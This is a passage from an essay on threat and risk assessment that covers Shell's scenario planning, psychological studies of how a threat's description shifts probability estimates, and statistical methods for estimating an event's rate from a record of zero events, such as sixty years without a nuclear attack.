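The next step is to write a few internally consistent futures, meaning that all the parts of each one could be true together. Wack's first attempt, for Shell's French company, combined two obvious unknowns: whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market. The four resulting scenarios didn't help with any decision, and neither did a set of four for the whole group in 1971. In September 1972 the planners presented six. In three of them, oil supplies were disrupted around 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. In the other three, the world somehow had enough oil.

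The planners included one of these comfortable futures, the "three miracles" scenario, partly to show how implausible it was. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of holding the reserves needed to meet demand in 1985, but the scenario required success in all of them. If there were four provinces and the finds were independent, the chance would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. The producer countries would also have to run down their oil willingly and put the money in the bank. And because there would be no spare capacity, the scenario required that there be no wars, accidents or unexpected peaks in demand. Managers whose plans depended on plentiful oil could now see what they were assuming.

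Managers then test their existing plans against each future. Shell asked its main refining and marketing companies to evaluate their strategies against two of the disruption scenarios, with a more hopeful one as a check. In 1973 the planners added two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. Anyone buying a defence could use the same method to estimate what they would lose by preparing for an attack that doesn't come.

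Wack came to think the real purpose of scenarios was to change managers' assumptions. Audiences in 1972 had been appreciative, but no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on what they heard. He concluded that managers act on a mental model of the world, which he called their "microcosm", and that a scenario has no effect unless it changes that model. He thought every set needed a "surprise-free" scenario, even though such futures rarely happen, because managers who could not find their own view in the set would reject all of it.

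### The debt to Herman Kahn

Scenario planning came to Shell from military planning. Herman Kahn, an American defence strategist notorious for arguing that a country could survive a nuclear war, used scenarios to think through such a war in detail. According to Turnbull's *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (2022), Kahn left RAND in 1961 and formed the Hudson Institute to sell its methods to corporations, and Shell was an early client. Wack met Kahn in 1965. Ted Newland, a Shell executive who became Wack's closest collaborator, pressed for a study of the company's prospects up to 2000, modelled on Kahn's approach.

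Shell also borrowed some of the content. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, says that Shell took a pair of scenarios it introduced in 1974 essentially verbatim from the Hudson Institute, including the style of the charts. Wack's own contribution seems to have been his attention to predetermined elements and to what managers already believed.

### Did the scenarios prepare Shell for 1973?

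*A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) gives the oil prices that Shell's planners considered. Three years before Jefferson became the company's chief economist in January 1974, the planners produced a probabilistic forecast in which oil stayed at or below $2.75 a barrel until 1975. The highest price in their scenario book of January 1973 was $6.15, in a future called "Energy Crisis". Jefferson had earlier given Shell's chairman a best guess of $10 to $12, and he writes that the actual rise was in line with what the two of them expected. The scenarios therefore had managers consider a price more than twice the forecast's maximum, but still only about half the price that oil reached. The planners also expected the disruption about two years too late.

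By Wack's account, the planners warned Shell's exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and told the refining side to expect slow growth. The company gave its national businesses more freedom to make decisions, and briefed the governments of consumer countries. When other oil companies stockpiled oil after the Iran-Iraq war broke out, Shell sold its excess before prices collapsed.

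The scenarios also contributed to an expensive mistake. The planners had reasoned that high oil prices would favour coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of a nuclear reactor business, Gulf General Atomics. Oil did become much more expensive, but Shell concluded that the reactor could not be built profitably at realistic prices, and its partner bought out its half in 1981.

Historians disagree about how much of the success story is true. Fosbrook argues that business publishers and journalists built the legend of Wack as a visionary, and calls the direct connection between the scenarios and Shell's strategy or profits "questionable". Fosbrook also cites three former Shell employees, including Jefferson, as saying it is an urban legend that the scenarios enabled the company to anticipate the oil crises. In *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), the historian Jenny Andersson treats the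 scenarios largely as a way to influence governments and the public, and notes that historians on Shell's payroll wrote the official company history. Turnbull, who used Wack's papers and British government archives, agrees that Wack's reputation owes a lot to later self-promotion, but finds that the forecasts did influence the company.

Turnbull also points out that other oil companies were warning governments about shortages, and a BP study had foreseen that OPEC might restrict supply. So Shell's planners weren't alone in expecting trouble, and the case that Shell decided better than its rivals rests heavily on Wack's own account. I would not be surprised if both accounts are partly true, but one company's success is weak evidence for a method.

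### Plausibility instead of probability

Most practitioners in Wack's tradition refuse to assign a probability to each scenario. Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, both former Shell planners, wrote in Harvard Business Review (2013) that the company's approach "has never really been about predicting the future". Shell's 1971 forecast helps explain this refusal, because it used probabilities and still left out the oil price that followed.

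Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, also offers a theoretical defence. He draws on the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who proposed asking how surprised someone would be if an event happened. The probabilities of rival outcomes must add up to 100%, so an analyst who gives any probability to a newly imagined outcome must take it from the others. Degrees of surprise don't have to add up to a fixed total, so an analyst can think of a tenth way to attack an airport without becoming any more or less surprised by the other nine. That suits threats, since nobody's list of them is complete. But a degree of surprise can't be multiplied by a loss, so a company can't use it to work out whether a £50 million defence is worth buying.

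Without probabilities, planners need other ways to judge a scenario's quality. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, summarise a study of climate scenarios published by 24 large Australian companies. The study's criteria included plausibility, coherence, internal consistency, transparency, creativity, relevance and whether investors could compare scenarios across companies. Most of the companies gave little detail about how they had built their scenarios.

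Plausibility is the hardest of these to apply, because it depends on who is judging. Chermack and colleagues also describe an exercise at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where planners wrote three futures that allowed for commercial spaceflight. The centre's leaders rejected them at a retreat in 2006, and many thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic. SpaceX began flying NASA's astronauts in 2020. The discussions started by the exercise apparently still helped the centre move towards partnerships with industry. Planners at NORAD had likewise dropped the scenario of an airliner crashing into the Pentagon as too unrealistic. In both cases, people with long experience rejected as implausible something that later happened.

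### Can a plausible story be too improbable to matter?

Every detail that makes a story more coherent and vivid also adds a condition that has to hold, and the "three miracles" scenario shows how quickly this lowers the probability. Planners who leave out probabilities still have a view of how likely events are. Wack wrote of the 1973 disruption that "we knew it would happen", which implies a probability of nearly 100%. Unstated estimates like this still affect decisions, but nobody can check their accuracy.

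One reply is that scenarios can be useful even if none of them comes true. *Scenario planning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that an exercise prepares people if they choose the right early indicators and can recognise which future they are in. They can also plan around whatever is common to all the scenarios. I think this is a good argument for cheap preparations, such as watching for a sign or rehearsing a response, but a less convincing one for a costly defence that has to compete with others for money.

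Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose keeping the scenarios and adding probabilities. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman (2026), in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, turn this idea into a procedure. A team writes scenarios, then breaks each one into the forces driving it and the signals that would show those forces at work. The team turns the signals into questions with clear answers and keeps the ones whose answers would matter most to the decision. Forecasters assign probabilities to the possible answers, and the team revises the scenarios as the forecasts change or the answers come in.

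For the 2001 plot, forecasters might have been asked whether the FBI would find someone with known terrorist links training on large jets before the end of the year. Suppose officials gave the plot a 1% chance and thought such a discovery ten times as likely if the plot existed as if it didn't. A "yes" should then have raised their estimate to about 9%. The factor of ten is hard to estimate, because forecasters can build a record on questions about flight schools, but there was no record of past suicide hijackings from which to learn how strongly a trainee pilot pointed to one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe a related problem in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They write that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the most extreme risks, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find.

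### Experiments on confidence and choice

Few researchers have tested Wack's claim that scenarios change how managers think. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, had MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margin or market share and put a confidence range around each forecast. After working with scenarios, the students gave wider ranges. That is probably an improvement, because such ranges are usually too narrow, but the study had no control group, and the students might have widened their ranges on a second attempt anyway.

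Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite in 1996. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast things like world population and Chicago's murder rate 50 years ahead. Students who had used one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group. The results may differ because of the control group, or because Schoemaker's students knew more about what they were forecasting.

Studies of experts are a better test. For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies. The participants, who included company executives and government planners, judged real investments in roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon. Each expert answered a questionnaire some days before the workshop, again after working through one scenario in the morning, and a third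 time after discussing all the scenarios in the afternoon.

| Workshop | Measure | Before | After all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| State transport department (343 judgements) | Share "highly certain" | 46% | 46% |
| Ocean port (285 judgements) | Average confidence | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| Federal agency (351 judgements) | Chose the least flexible strategy | 65% | 50% |
| Federal agency (351 judgements) | Chose the second most flexible strategy | 12% | 23% |
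| Federal agency (351 judgements) | Chose the most flexible strategy | 7% | 11% |

Average confidence hardly changed, although 55% of the individual judgements changed in the first workshop and 70% in the second. Experts who had started out certain were the least likely to change their minds. At the port, 37% of the judgements they had been certain of changed after a single scenario, compared with 71% overall.

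I find the effect of that single scenario the most worrying result for threat assessment. When experts changed their minds about an investment that their group had rated useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were in the investment's favour, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. For investments that the group had rated wasteful, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. The organisers had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so the experts' judgements were shifting to suit whichever scenario they were given, however likely it was. For the same reason, officials who spend a day on a drone attack scenario may well favour anti-drone equipment afterwards.

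These results warrant some caution. Because the workshops served real planning decisions, Phadnis and colleagues could not have a control group to show how many answers would have changed anyway when people were asked the same question twice. The 351 judgements on flexibility came from only 27 experts answering 13 questions each, which makes that finding less secure than its reported p-value (below 0.001) suggests. The planning horizon was 30 years, so the researchers could measure whether experts changed their minds but not whether their new judgements were more accurate.

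### When there is an opponent

Shell's study of Iran is the part of its work closest to threat assessment, since the planners asked what another party would do in its own interest. The same approach would have worked on hijacking in 2001. Defences aboard airliners were weak and would stay weak for the near future, and the main uncertainty was whether any group had suicidal pilots. But Iran was easier to study than al-Qaeda, because its reserves and revenues were reasonably well known and it had no need to hide its aims.

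Testing a plan against several scenarios also works differently when someone on the other side can choose between them. Suppose a city can afford either fixed barriers or a mobile response team, and expects these losses, in millions of pounds (the figures are invented):

| Defence | Truck bomb | Drone | Insider | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 10 | 80 | 40 | 43 | 80 |
| Response team | 50 | 50 | 40 | 47 | 50 |

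If the attackers can see the barriers and are able to use a drone, they will use the drone, so the response team is the better choice. If they cannot use drones, the barriers are better. A planner who assumes that the three attacks are equally likely whatever the defences would buy the barriers. The decision therefore depends on an estimate of the attackers' capability, which the scenarios alone don't provide.

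Some planners now include opponents in their scenarios. Chermack and colleagues describe "option games", in which Smit and Moraitis combine scenarios with game theory to value investments such as a staged airport expansion or a mining company's acquisitions. Users list the other players, work out how each would respond, and weigh the benefit of waiting against that of moving first.

That trade-off makes it harder to tell what the experts' shift towards flexible strategies means for security. Keeping options open is often sensible when the future is uncertain. Against an attacker, though, a visible commitment such as a reinforced door on every airliner can block a method of attack altogether, while a flexible reserve may only limit the damage. The experts in the workshops were judging roads and ports, with no attacker trying to defeat them. A test closer to security conditions would let a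 second team change its attack after seeing the first team's defences. It would score the first team on how much damage the attack still caused.

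## How the description of a threat changes its estimated probability

In workshops run by Phadnis and colleagues, transport experts shifted their judgements towards whichever scenario they had just worked through. Psychologists have found similar effects on probability estimates since the 1970s. People, including professional forecasters, often give different probabilities for the same event when it is described differently.

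### Imagining the event

Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, found that those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the defending college football champions. Those who imagined a good season more often predicted that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, a post-season match for successful teams, but they did not predict a better season record than those who imagined a bad one.

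In earlier studies, people who explained a hypothetical event then thought it more likely, and the researchers believed this was because they had worked out causes for it. Carroll had some students only imagine an outcome and others explain it as well, and the two groups' answers were no different. He concluded that an event seems more probable simply because it has become easier to picture. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

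Students imagining a football season differ greatly from officials imagining an attack, and the second experiment found the effect on only one of its two measures. But a book chapter by Reynolds and co-authors lists five other studies with results similar to Carroll's. In one, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. In later experiments, imagining an event repeatedly strengthened the effect.

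How easily people can think of examples seems to affect their judgment more than how many they think of. Kitzmann and Mistele, in *The Availability Heuristic*, describe an experiment in which one group recalled six occasions when they had been assertive and another recalled twelve. Most people struggled to get past about eight, and the group asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive. Similarly, a red cell that struggles for an afternoon to make an attack work may come to think the attack less likely. That is reasonable if real attackers would run into the same obstacles, but not if the red cell struggled only because it lacked a chemist.

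### Adding a cause

Shell's "three miracles" scenario became less probable with each condition it needed. In general, P(A and B) ≤ P(B), because every year in which both A and B happen is also a year in which B happens. People often break this rule, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman published the best-known study of how a threat's description changes its estimated probability in 1983. Some of their evidence came from 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts and many with experience using scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The researchers also asked about oil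 consumption, and had asked 245 Canadian students similar questions that April.

| Respondents | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Suspension of relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and suspension: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and the same fall: 0.36% |
| Students | Flood in North America drowning over 1,000: 2.2% | Californian earthquake causing such a flood: 3.1% |

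These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. The forecasters who read about Poland gave an estimate more than three times as high, although the event they judged cannot be the more likely of the two. The gap was smaller for oil. Tversky and Kahneman suspected this was because anyone asked about a huge fall in consumption would think of high prices even if the question didn't mention them.

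No forecaster contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. The higher figure is also defensible. Reading about Poland may have reminded that group of a realistic route to a diplomatic break, while the others thought of no route and guessed too low, at 0.14%. The experiment shows that the two answers are incompatible, but not which one is wrong. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is weak evidence about probabilities this small. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that people tend to overestimate outcomes that fit a good story, underestimate ones that don't, or both. They also noted that they had designed their problems to produce the fallacy, so their results don't show how common it is in ordinary work.

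For attacks, the added detail is often a motive. In another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, 171 students ranked possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. The suspect was a secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling. One version of the list included the finding that he had killed an employee. The other version added a motive, "to prevent him from talking to the police", which made the finding a special case of the first. Half of the students who saw the motive ranked the killing as more likely than his being a drug addict, compared with 23% of those who saw no motive. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive has this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself, and doesn't occur to people as soon as they hear about the act.

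In 1999, the FAA's analysts assumed a motive that made a suicide hijacking look pointless. Adding "in order to kill as many people as possible" to the description would have narrowed the event, but it would probably have raised their estimate of its probability.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination, but warned against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. A story about a plan that succeeds follows a single chain of likely steps and leaves out the dozens of unlikely ways in which even a careful plan can fail. An assessor who judges an attack by its most coherent story will therefore tend to overestimate its chance of success.

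### Splitting a category into parts

The same thing happens when an assessor replaces a general category with a list. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) offers an explanation, which is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for its alternative, then:

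judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Splitting a description into parts, which psychologists call unpacking, usually makes the event seem more probable. "Death due to an accident" covers the same cases as "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident", but people generally give the longer version a higher probability.

In an invented example, "an attack on the airport" has a support of 2 and "no attack" has a support of 18, so the judged probability of an attack is 2/20, or 10%. The evidence stays the same, but the organiser replaces "an attack" with "a bombing, a shooting, a drone attack or any other attack". If each of the four gets a support of 1, the probability rises to 4/22, or 18%. If the organiser instead unpacks "no attack" into nobody planning one, the police arresting the planners, and the planners giving up, its support might rise to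 30, and the probability of an attack would fall to 2/32, or 6%.

The probabilities of several rival outcomes, judged one at a time, therefore tend to add up to more than 100%, as the British analysts' figures for the four tribes did. When there are only two possibilities, support theory implies that their probabilities should add up to exactly 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, so the formula is only an approximation.

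In experiments Philip Tetlock described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, specialists on countries such as Canada and Japan worked through scenarios of the country's future and then gave probabilities. Each future seemed likelier once the experts had thought it through, but some of them did not lower the probabilities of the others to match, so their totals rose above 100%. The experts he called foxes, who draw on many different ideas, were more prone to this than the hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. This is awkward for advocates of scenario planning, because the people they would most want to take part are those who readily consider several futures.

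### Leaving a branch off the tree

Unpacking increases the estimated probability of whatever is on the list. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested what happens to the things that are missing. The study used a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start, with six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems. Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with three of the named branches removed.

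The failures from the missing branches should have moved into "all other problems", but only about half did. If the missing branches had accounted for 40 of the 100 failures, for example, about 20 would have gone to "other" and 20 to the causes still listed. The share that moved to "other" was even smaller among people who weren't mechanics. The researchers also found that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important, while adding detail to the whole tree had little effect.

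In *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why people neglect the "all other problems" branch of a fault tree. The main one was availability, meaning that people did not think of causes the diagram left out. Unclear categories added to the neglect.

Car failures are fairly easy to list because mechanics have seen most of them. But nobody had ever seen a suicide hijacking, and Al Gore's commission on aviation security left it out of its report, so anyone estimating from that report would have had to count it under "other". Past experience can also lead people to leave out possibilities. Kitzmann and Mistele quote the geographer Robert Kates, who observed in 1962 that managers on flood plains seemed to treat the worst flood they had recently experienced as the largest one worth worrying about.

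### The number of possible answers

The number of answers a questionnaire offers can also shift an estimate. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Rottenstreich, 2003) uses the weather as an example. "Will Sunday be hotter than any other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, so someone with no information would start at 50%. "Which day will be the hottest?" suggests seven, so the same person would start at one in seven, or about 14%. In four studies, people's answers leaned towards whichever starting point the wording suggested. Psychologists call this partition dependence.

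*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) extended the finding in five studies. Two demonstrated the effect, both for separate events and for quantities divided into ranges. In two more, the effect weakened as people knew more about the subject. In the last, it also appeared among leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes drawing up such questions. Fox and Clemen think people start by dividing probability equally among the listed answers and then adjust too little for what they know. They argue that this also partly explains the effect with fault trees, because availability and unclear categories can't fully account for their results.

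For a threat, the difference can change a decision. Say a port wants the probability that a cyber-attack will close it for more than a week next year. An assessor privately thinks the chance is 2%, but gives the equal split a weight of one fifth. With *n* possible answers and a private belief *p*, the estimate is:

estimate = 0.2 × (1/*n*) + 0.8 × *p*

| Question | Possible answers | Equal split | Estimate |
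|---|---|---|---|
| Will a cyber-attack close the port for more than a week? | Yes, no | 50% | 11.6% |
| What is the longest closure a cyber-attack will cause? | Five levels, from none to more than a week | 20% | 5.6% |
| Which type of attack will be the first to close the port for more than a week? | Eight, with "none" as one of them | 12.5% | 4.1% |

The third question differs slightly from the others because two attacks could each close the port for a week in the same year, but that is unlikely enough to ignore. The £50 million defence from the earlier example is worth buying if the probability is above 5%. The port would buy it based on the answer to either of the first two questions but not the third, although the assessor believed throughout that the probability was 2%.

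The weight of one fifth is invented, but *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, a study of how to reduce partition dependence, uses a model of this general form. The model adds the support for an event to a term for the belief that all the events are equally likely.

The eight-answer question also inflates the total probability of an attack. If the assessor thinks each of the seven types of attack has a 2% chance, the total should be 14%. The questionnaire produces seven estimates of 4.1%, or about 29% altogether, which is twice what the assessor believes. So the longer list gives the port a lower estimate for a cyber-attack than the yes/no question did, but too high an estimate for attacks in general.

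### How well the effect replicates

Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated most of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans recruited online. Half saw each question in a yes/no wording and half saw it in a wording that brought the full set of possibilities to mind. The median answers were:

| Event | Yes/no wording | Full-set wording | Equal split over the full set |
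|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the week's hottest day | 24% | 15% | 14% |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse league | 20% | 15% | 14% |
| IBM's shares rise most among 30 companies | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| The hottest day falls on a weekday | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| A job applicant gets an offer | 70% | 50% | 10% |

All five medians moved in the expected direction, though the difference for IBM's shares was not statistically significant. Most effects were smaller than in 2003. Ding and Feldman called the replication mostly successful, but FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists it as "mixed".

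A yes/no wording also seems to pull people towards 50% less strongly than the theory suggests. For the question about Sunday, only 19% of the people who saw that wording answered within five points of 50%, while 34% answered within five points of one in seven. Apparently many people count the days of the week whatever the wording, so the 11.6% in the port example is probably too high.

The last question in the table is also worrying because a few friendly adjectives affected the estimates much more than the wording of the question did. Participants knew that the company would make offers to 10 of its 100 applicants, and they read part of a letter describing this applicant as cheerful, bright and hard-working. Both groups' median estimates were at least five times the base rate.

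The replication also failed to show that the wording affects what people choose. In the 2003 study, people could take $10 or gamble on winning $50 if a named company's shares rose more than those of the other 29. With the yes/no wording, 23% gambled, compared with 11% with the other wording. In the replication the figures were 21% and 24%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ding and Feldman did not pay out on the choices, whereas the original researchers did for some participants. There is better evidence that layout affects the numbers people write down than that it affects what they do. If an agency uses those numbers to set a budget, layout could affect the budget even if it doesn't affect people's choices.

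### Remedies that researchers have tested

Small changes to the question greatly reduce the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure cannot be higher than the first.

| Version of the question | Students | Gave the second figure as higher |
|---|---|---|
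| Percentages | 147 | 65% |
| Percentages, with a prior question on how many were over 55 | 159 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 117 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, with the prior question | 360 | 11% |

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, has argued that asking for frequencies instead of probabilities can make many of these biases disappear. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins sympathises with Gigerenzer's general approach but not with his wish to overturn the earlier findings. In the health survey, at least, asking for counts reduced the error but did not remove it.

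Threat assessors can use the prior question fairly easily. In Istanbul that would have meant asking each forecaster for the chance of an invasion of Poland, and for the chance of a diplomatic break with and without one. Counting is harder to apply. A hundred men in a survey are real people and easy to picture, but "a thousand years like 1983" is an abstraction, and the health survey is no evidence that counting imaginary years works as well.

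Knowledge of the subject reduces partition dependence, but the decision analysts in Fox and Clemen's last study show that expertise does not eliminate it. An organiser can also divide the experts into two groups and give them different lists, much as Kahneman recommended comparing several reference classes. If the port's experts say 11% on one form and 4% on another, neither figure should go into a budget before someone has asked them why the two differ. Readers of any expert survey, including the 2026 Delphi study of AI risks, should check which answers the experts could choose from before they look at the averages.

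Making experts' probabilities add up to 100% corrects the kind of total Tetlock found, but it doesn't give any probability to a threat missing from the list. Four listed attacks at 40% each drop to 25% each, and a fifth that nobody listed stays at zero. The mechanics' results suggest raising the figure experts give for "other", but Fischhoff and colleagues could say by how much only because they had removed the branches themselves. With attacks, nobody knows how many branches are missing. A red cell can supply some of them before the experts start estimating, but it should describe each one in about as much detail as the listed threats, or the new ones will seem more likely just because their descriptions are fuller.

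## Estimating a rate from zero events

By August 2005, sixty years had passed since the atomic bombing of Nagasaki without another nuclear attack. Dividing zero attacks by sixty years gives a rate of zero, which would be foolish to use for planning. The record is still good evidence against high rates, though it does little to distinguish between low ones. If the chance of an attack had been 20% every year, the chance of sixty years without one would have been about 1 in 650,000. At 1% a year, it would have been 55%, and at 0.1%, 94%.

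Statisticians have several ways to estimate a probability from a record of zero events. For the chance of a nuclear attack in the ten years after 2005, the best-known methods give estimates of 7% and 14% and an upper limit of 39%. Experts surveyed that year gave an average of 29%, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024).

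### The rule of three

The upper limit comes from the rule of three, which assumes that every year has the same probability *p* of an attack and that the years are independent. The chance of *n* quiet years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rule finds the value of *p* at which an empty record would have been a 5% fluke:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For sixty years without an event, the exact limit is 4.9% a year and the rule gives 5%. A yearly chance of 4.9% means a 39% chance of at least one event in ten years.

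Medical researchers use the same calculation when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses it to choose the size of a trial. Its example is a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take an additional treatment and none loses any hearing, doctors can be 90% confident that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%.

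The limit doesn't show which rates below it are more likely, so it is not an estimate. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson describe a hospital that changes how it treats sepsis. Nationally, about 1 in 100 cases ends in an avoidable death, and the hospital then has none among 50 patients. The rule of three gives a limit of 6%, and the hospital would need more than 300 patients without such a death to get it below 1%. They suggest 2/(5*n*) as a best estimate, which is 0.8% for the hospital. For sixty years without a nuclear attack, the formula gives 0.7% a year, or about 6% over ten years.

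Using the limit as a cautious estimate can also lead people to underestimate a threat. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe how Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a metabolic disorder that affects about one baby in 250,000. The test was experimental and had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. Using the rule of three's limit as the false positive rate gave the baby about a 2% chance of having the disorder, while using their best estimate of that rate gave 5%. A security team that applied the rule to a new sensor's false alarms would likewise underestimate the chance that the first alarm was real.

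### Laplace's rule of succession

To get a probability instead of a limit, an assessor needs a prior, meaning a set of beliefs about *p* from before the record began. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* quiet years, the weight on each value is proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of a quiet record at that value. The chance that the next *z* years are quiet too is then:

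∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᶻ d*p* ÷ ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *z* + 1)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. After sixty quiet years, the probability of ten more is 61/71, which leaves a 14% chance of an attack in that decade. The chance of an attack in the next year alone is 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* quiet years, or 1.6% here. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) explain in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* that this is equivalent to adding one imaginary attack and one imaginary quiet year to the record.

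That imaginary attack is a strong assumption. With no record at all, the formula gives ten years without an attack a chance of only 1 in 11, so an assessor who used Laplace's prior in August 1945 would have put the chance of another nuclear attack by 1955 at 91%. Winkler and colleagues object that priors like this one put half their weight on probabilities above 50%, which are usually absurd for a rare event.

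### The Jeffreys prior

The British statistician Harold Jeffreys wanted a rule for choosing priors that didn't depend on how people express a quantity. An assessor who thinks in attacks per century should reach the same answer as one who thinks in years between attacks. Treating every value as equally likely doesn't work, because someone who thinks all rates are equally likely can't also think all waiting times are. *Estimating meteor rates using Bayesian inference* (2011) gives Jeffreys's prior for events that arrive at random at a steady rate λ as proportional to 1/√λ.

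Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance of another *t* quiet years after *T* quiet years is √(*T*/(*T* + *t*)). For the nuclear record, the chance of another 10 quiet years is √(60/70), or 93%, which leaves a 7% chance of an attack. This is about half of Laplace's figure because the Jeffreys prior puts more weight on low rates.

Some writers use the name "Jeffreys prior" for a different prior, proportional to 1/λ. *Inferring the intensity of Poisson processes* points out that this prior fails when no events have occurred. It then puts infinitely more weight on rates close to zero than on all the others, so an assessor who used it would conclude that an attack will never come.

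The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a milder version of that idea in 1932. He assigned a 50% chance to the event never happening and applied Laplace's prior to the rest. The formula for his rule in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) gives a 0.2% chance of a nuclear attack in the ten years after 2005. That is hard to defend for a weapon that the United States had already used twice. The rule would make more sense for an attack that may be technically impossible, provided that any such impossibility is permanent.

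### When to start counting, and what to count

Sevilla and Erdil also give a version of Laplace's rule for continuous time, in which the chance of no attack in the next *t* years is *T*/(*T* + *t*). If the assessor starts the record at the most recent attack, that attack doesn't count, because it is there by construction. The answer then depends heavily on the starting date:

| Record up to 2005 starts in | Quiet years | Jeffreys | Laplace | 95% limit |
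|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945, after Nagasaki | 60 | 7% | 14% | 39% |
| 1949, when a second country had the bomb | 56 | 8% | 15% | 41% |
| 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up | 14 | 24% | 42% | 88% |

All the figures are for the next ten years. Each start date can be defended. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) questions whether the attacks of 1945 are relevant today, partly because Japan did not know that nuclear weapons existed, so the threat of them could not have coerced it into surrender. Someone worried about terrorists with a stolen Soviet warhead might prefer to start in 1991. But a later start counts fewer years without an attack, so the estimate depends more on the prior. Most of the jump to 42% comes from the imaginary attack that Laplace's rule adds, which raises the estimate far more when the record is 14 years long than when it is 60.

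Choosing a later start also implies that the world changed at that point, which is hard to prove from a quiet period. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) examined the relative peace from 1940 to 2003, when five or fewer large wars began. In simulations with a constant rate of war, most histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful. At that constant rate, the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War would be 43% per century.

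The unit of time can also affect the estimate. Sevilla and Erdil imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes in ten years and want the chance of one in the next ten. The one who treats the decade as a single trial gets 1/3 from Laplace's original rule, while the one who counts ten yearly trials gets 10/21, or 48%. Their continuous version of the rule gives 50% whatever the unit. The choice makes little difference after sixty years without a nuclear attack, when the chance of one in the next decade is 12.5% counting in decades and 14.3% counting in days.

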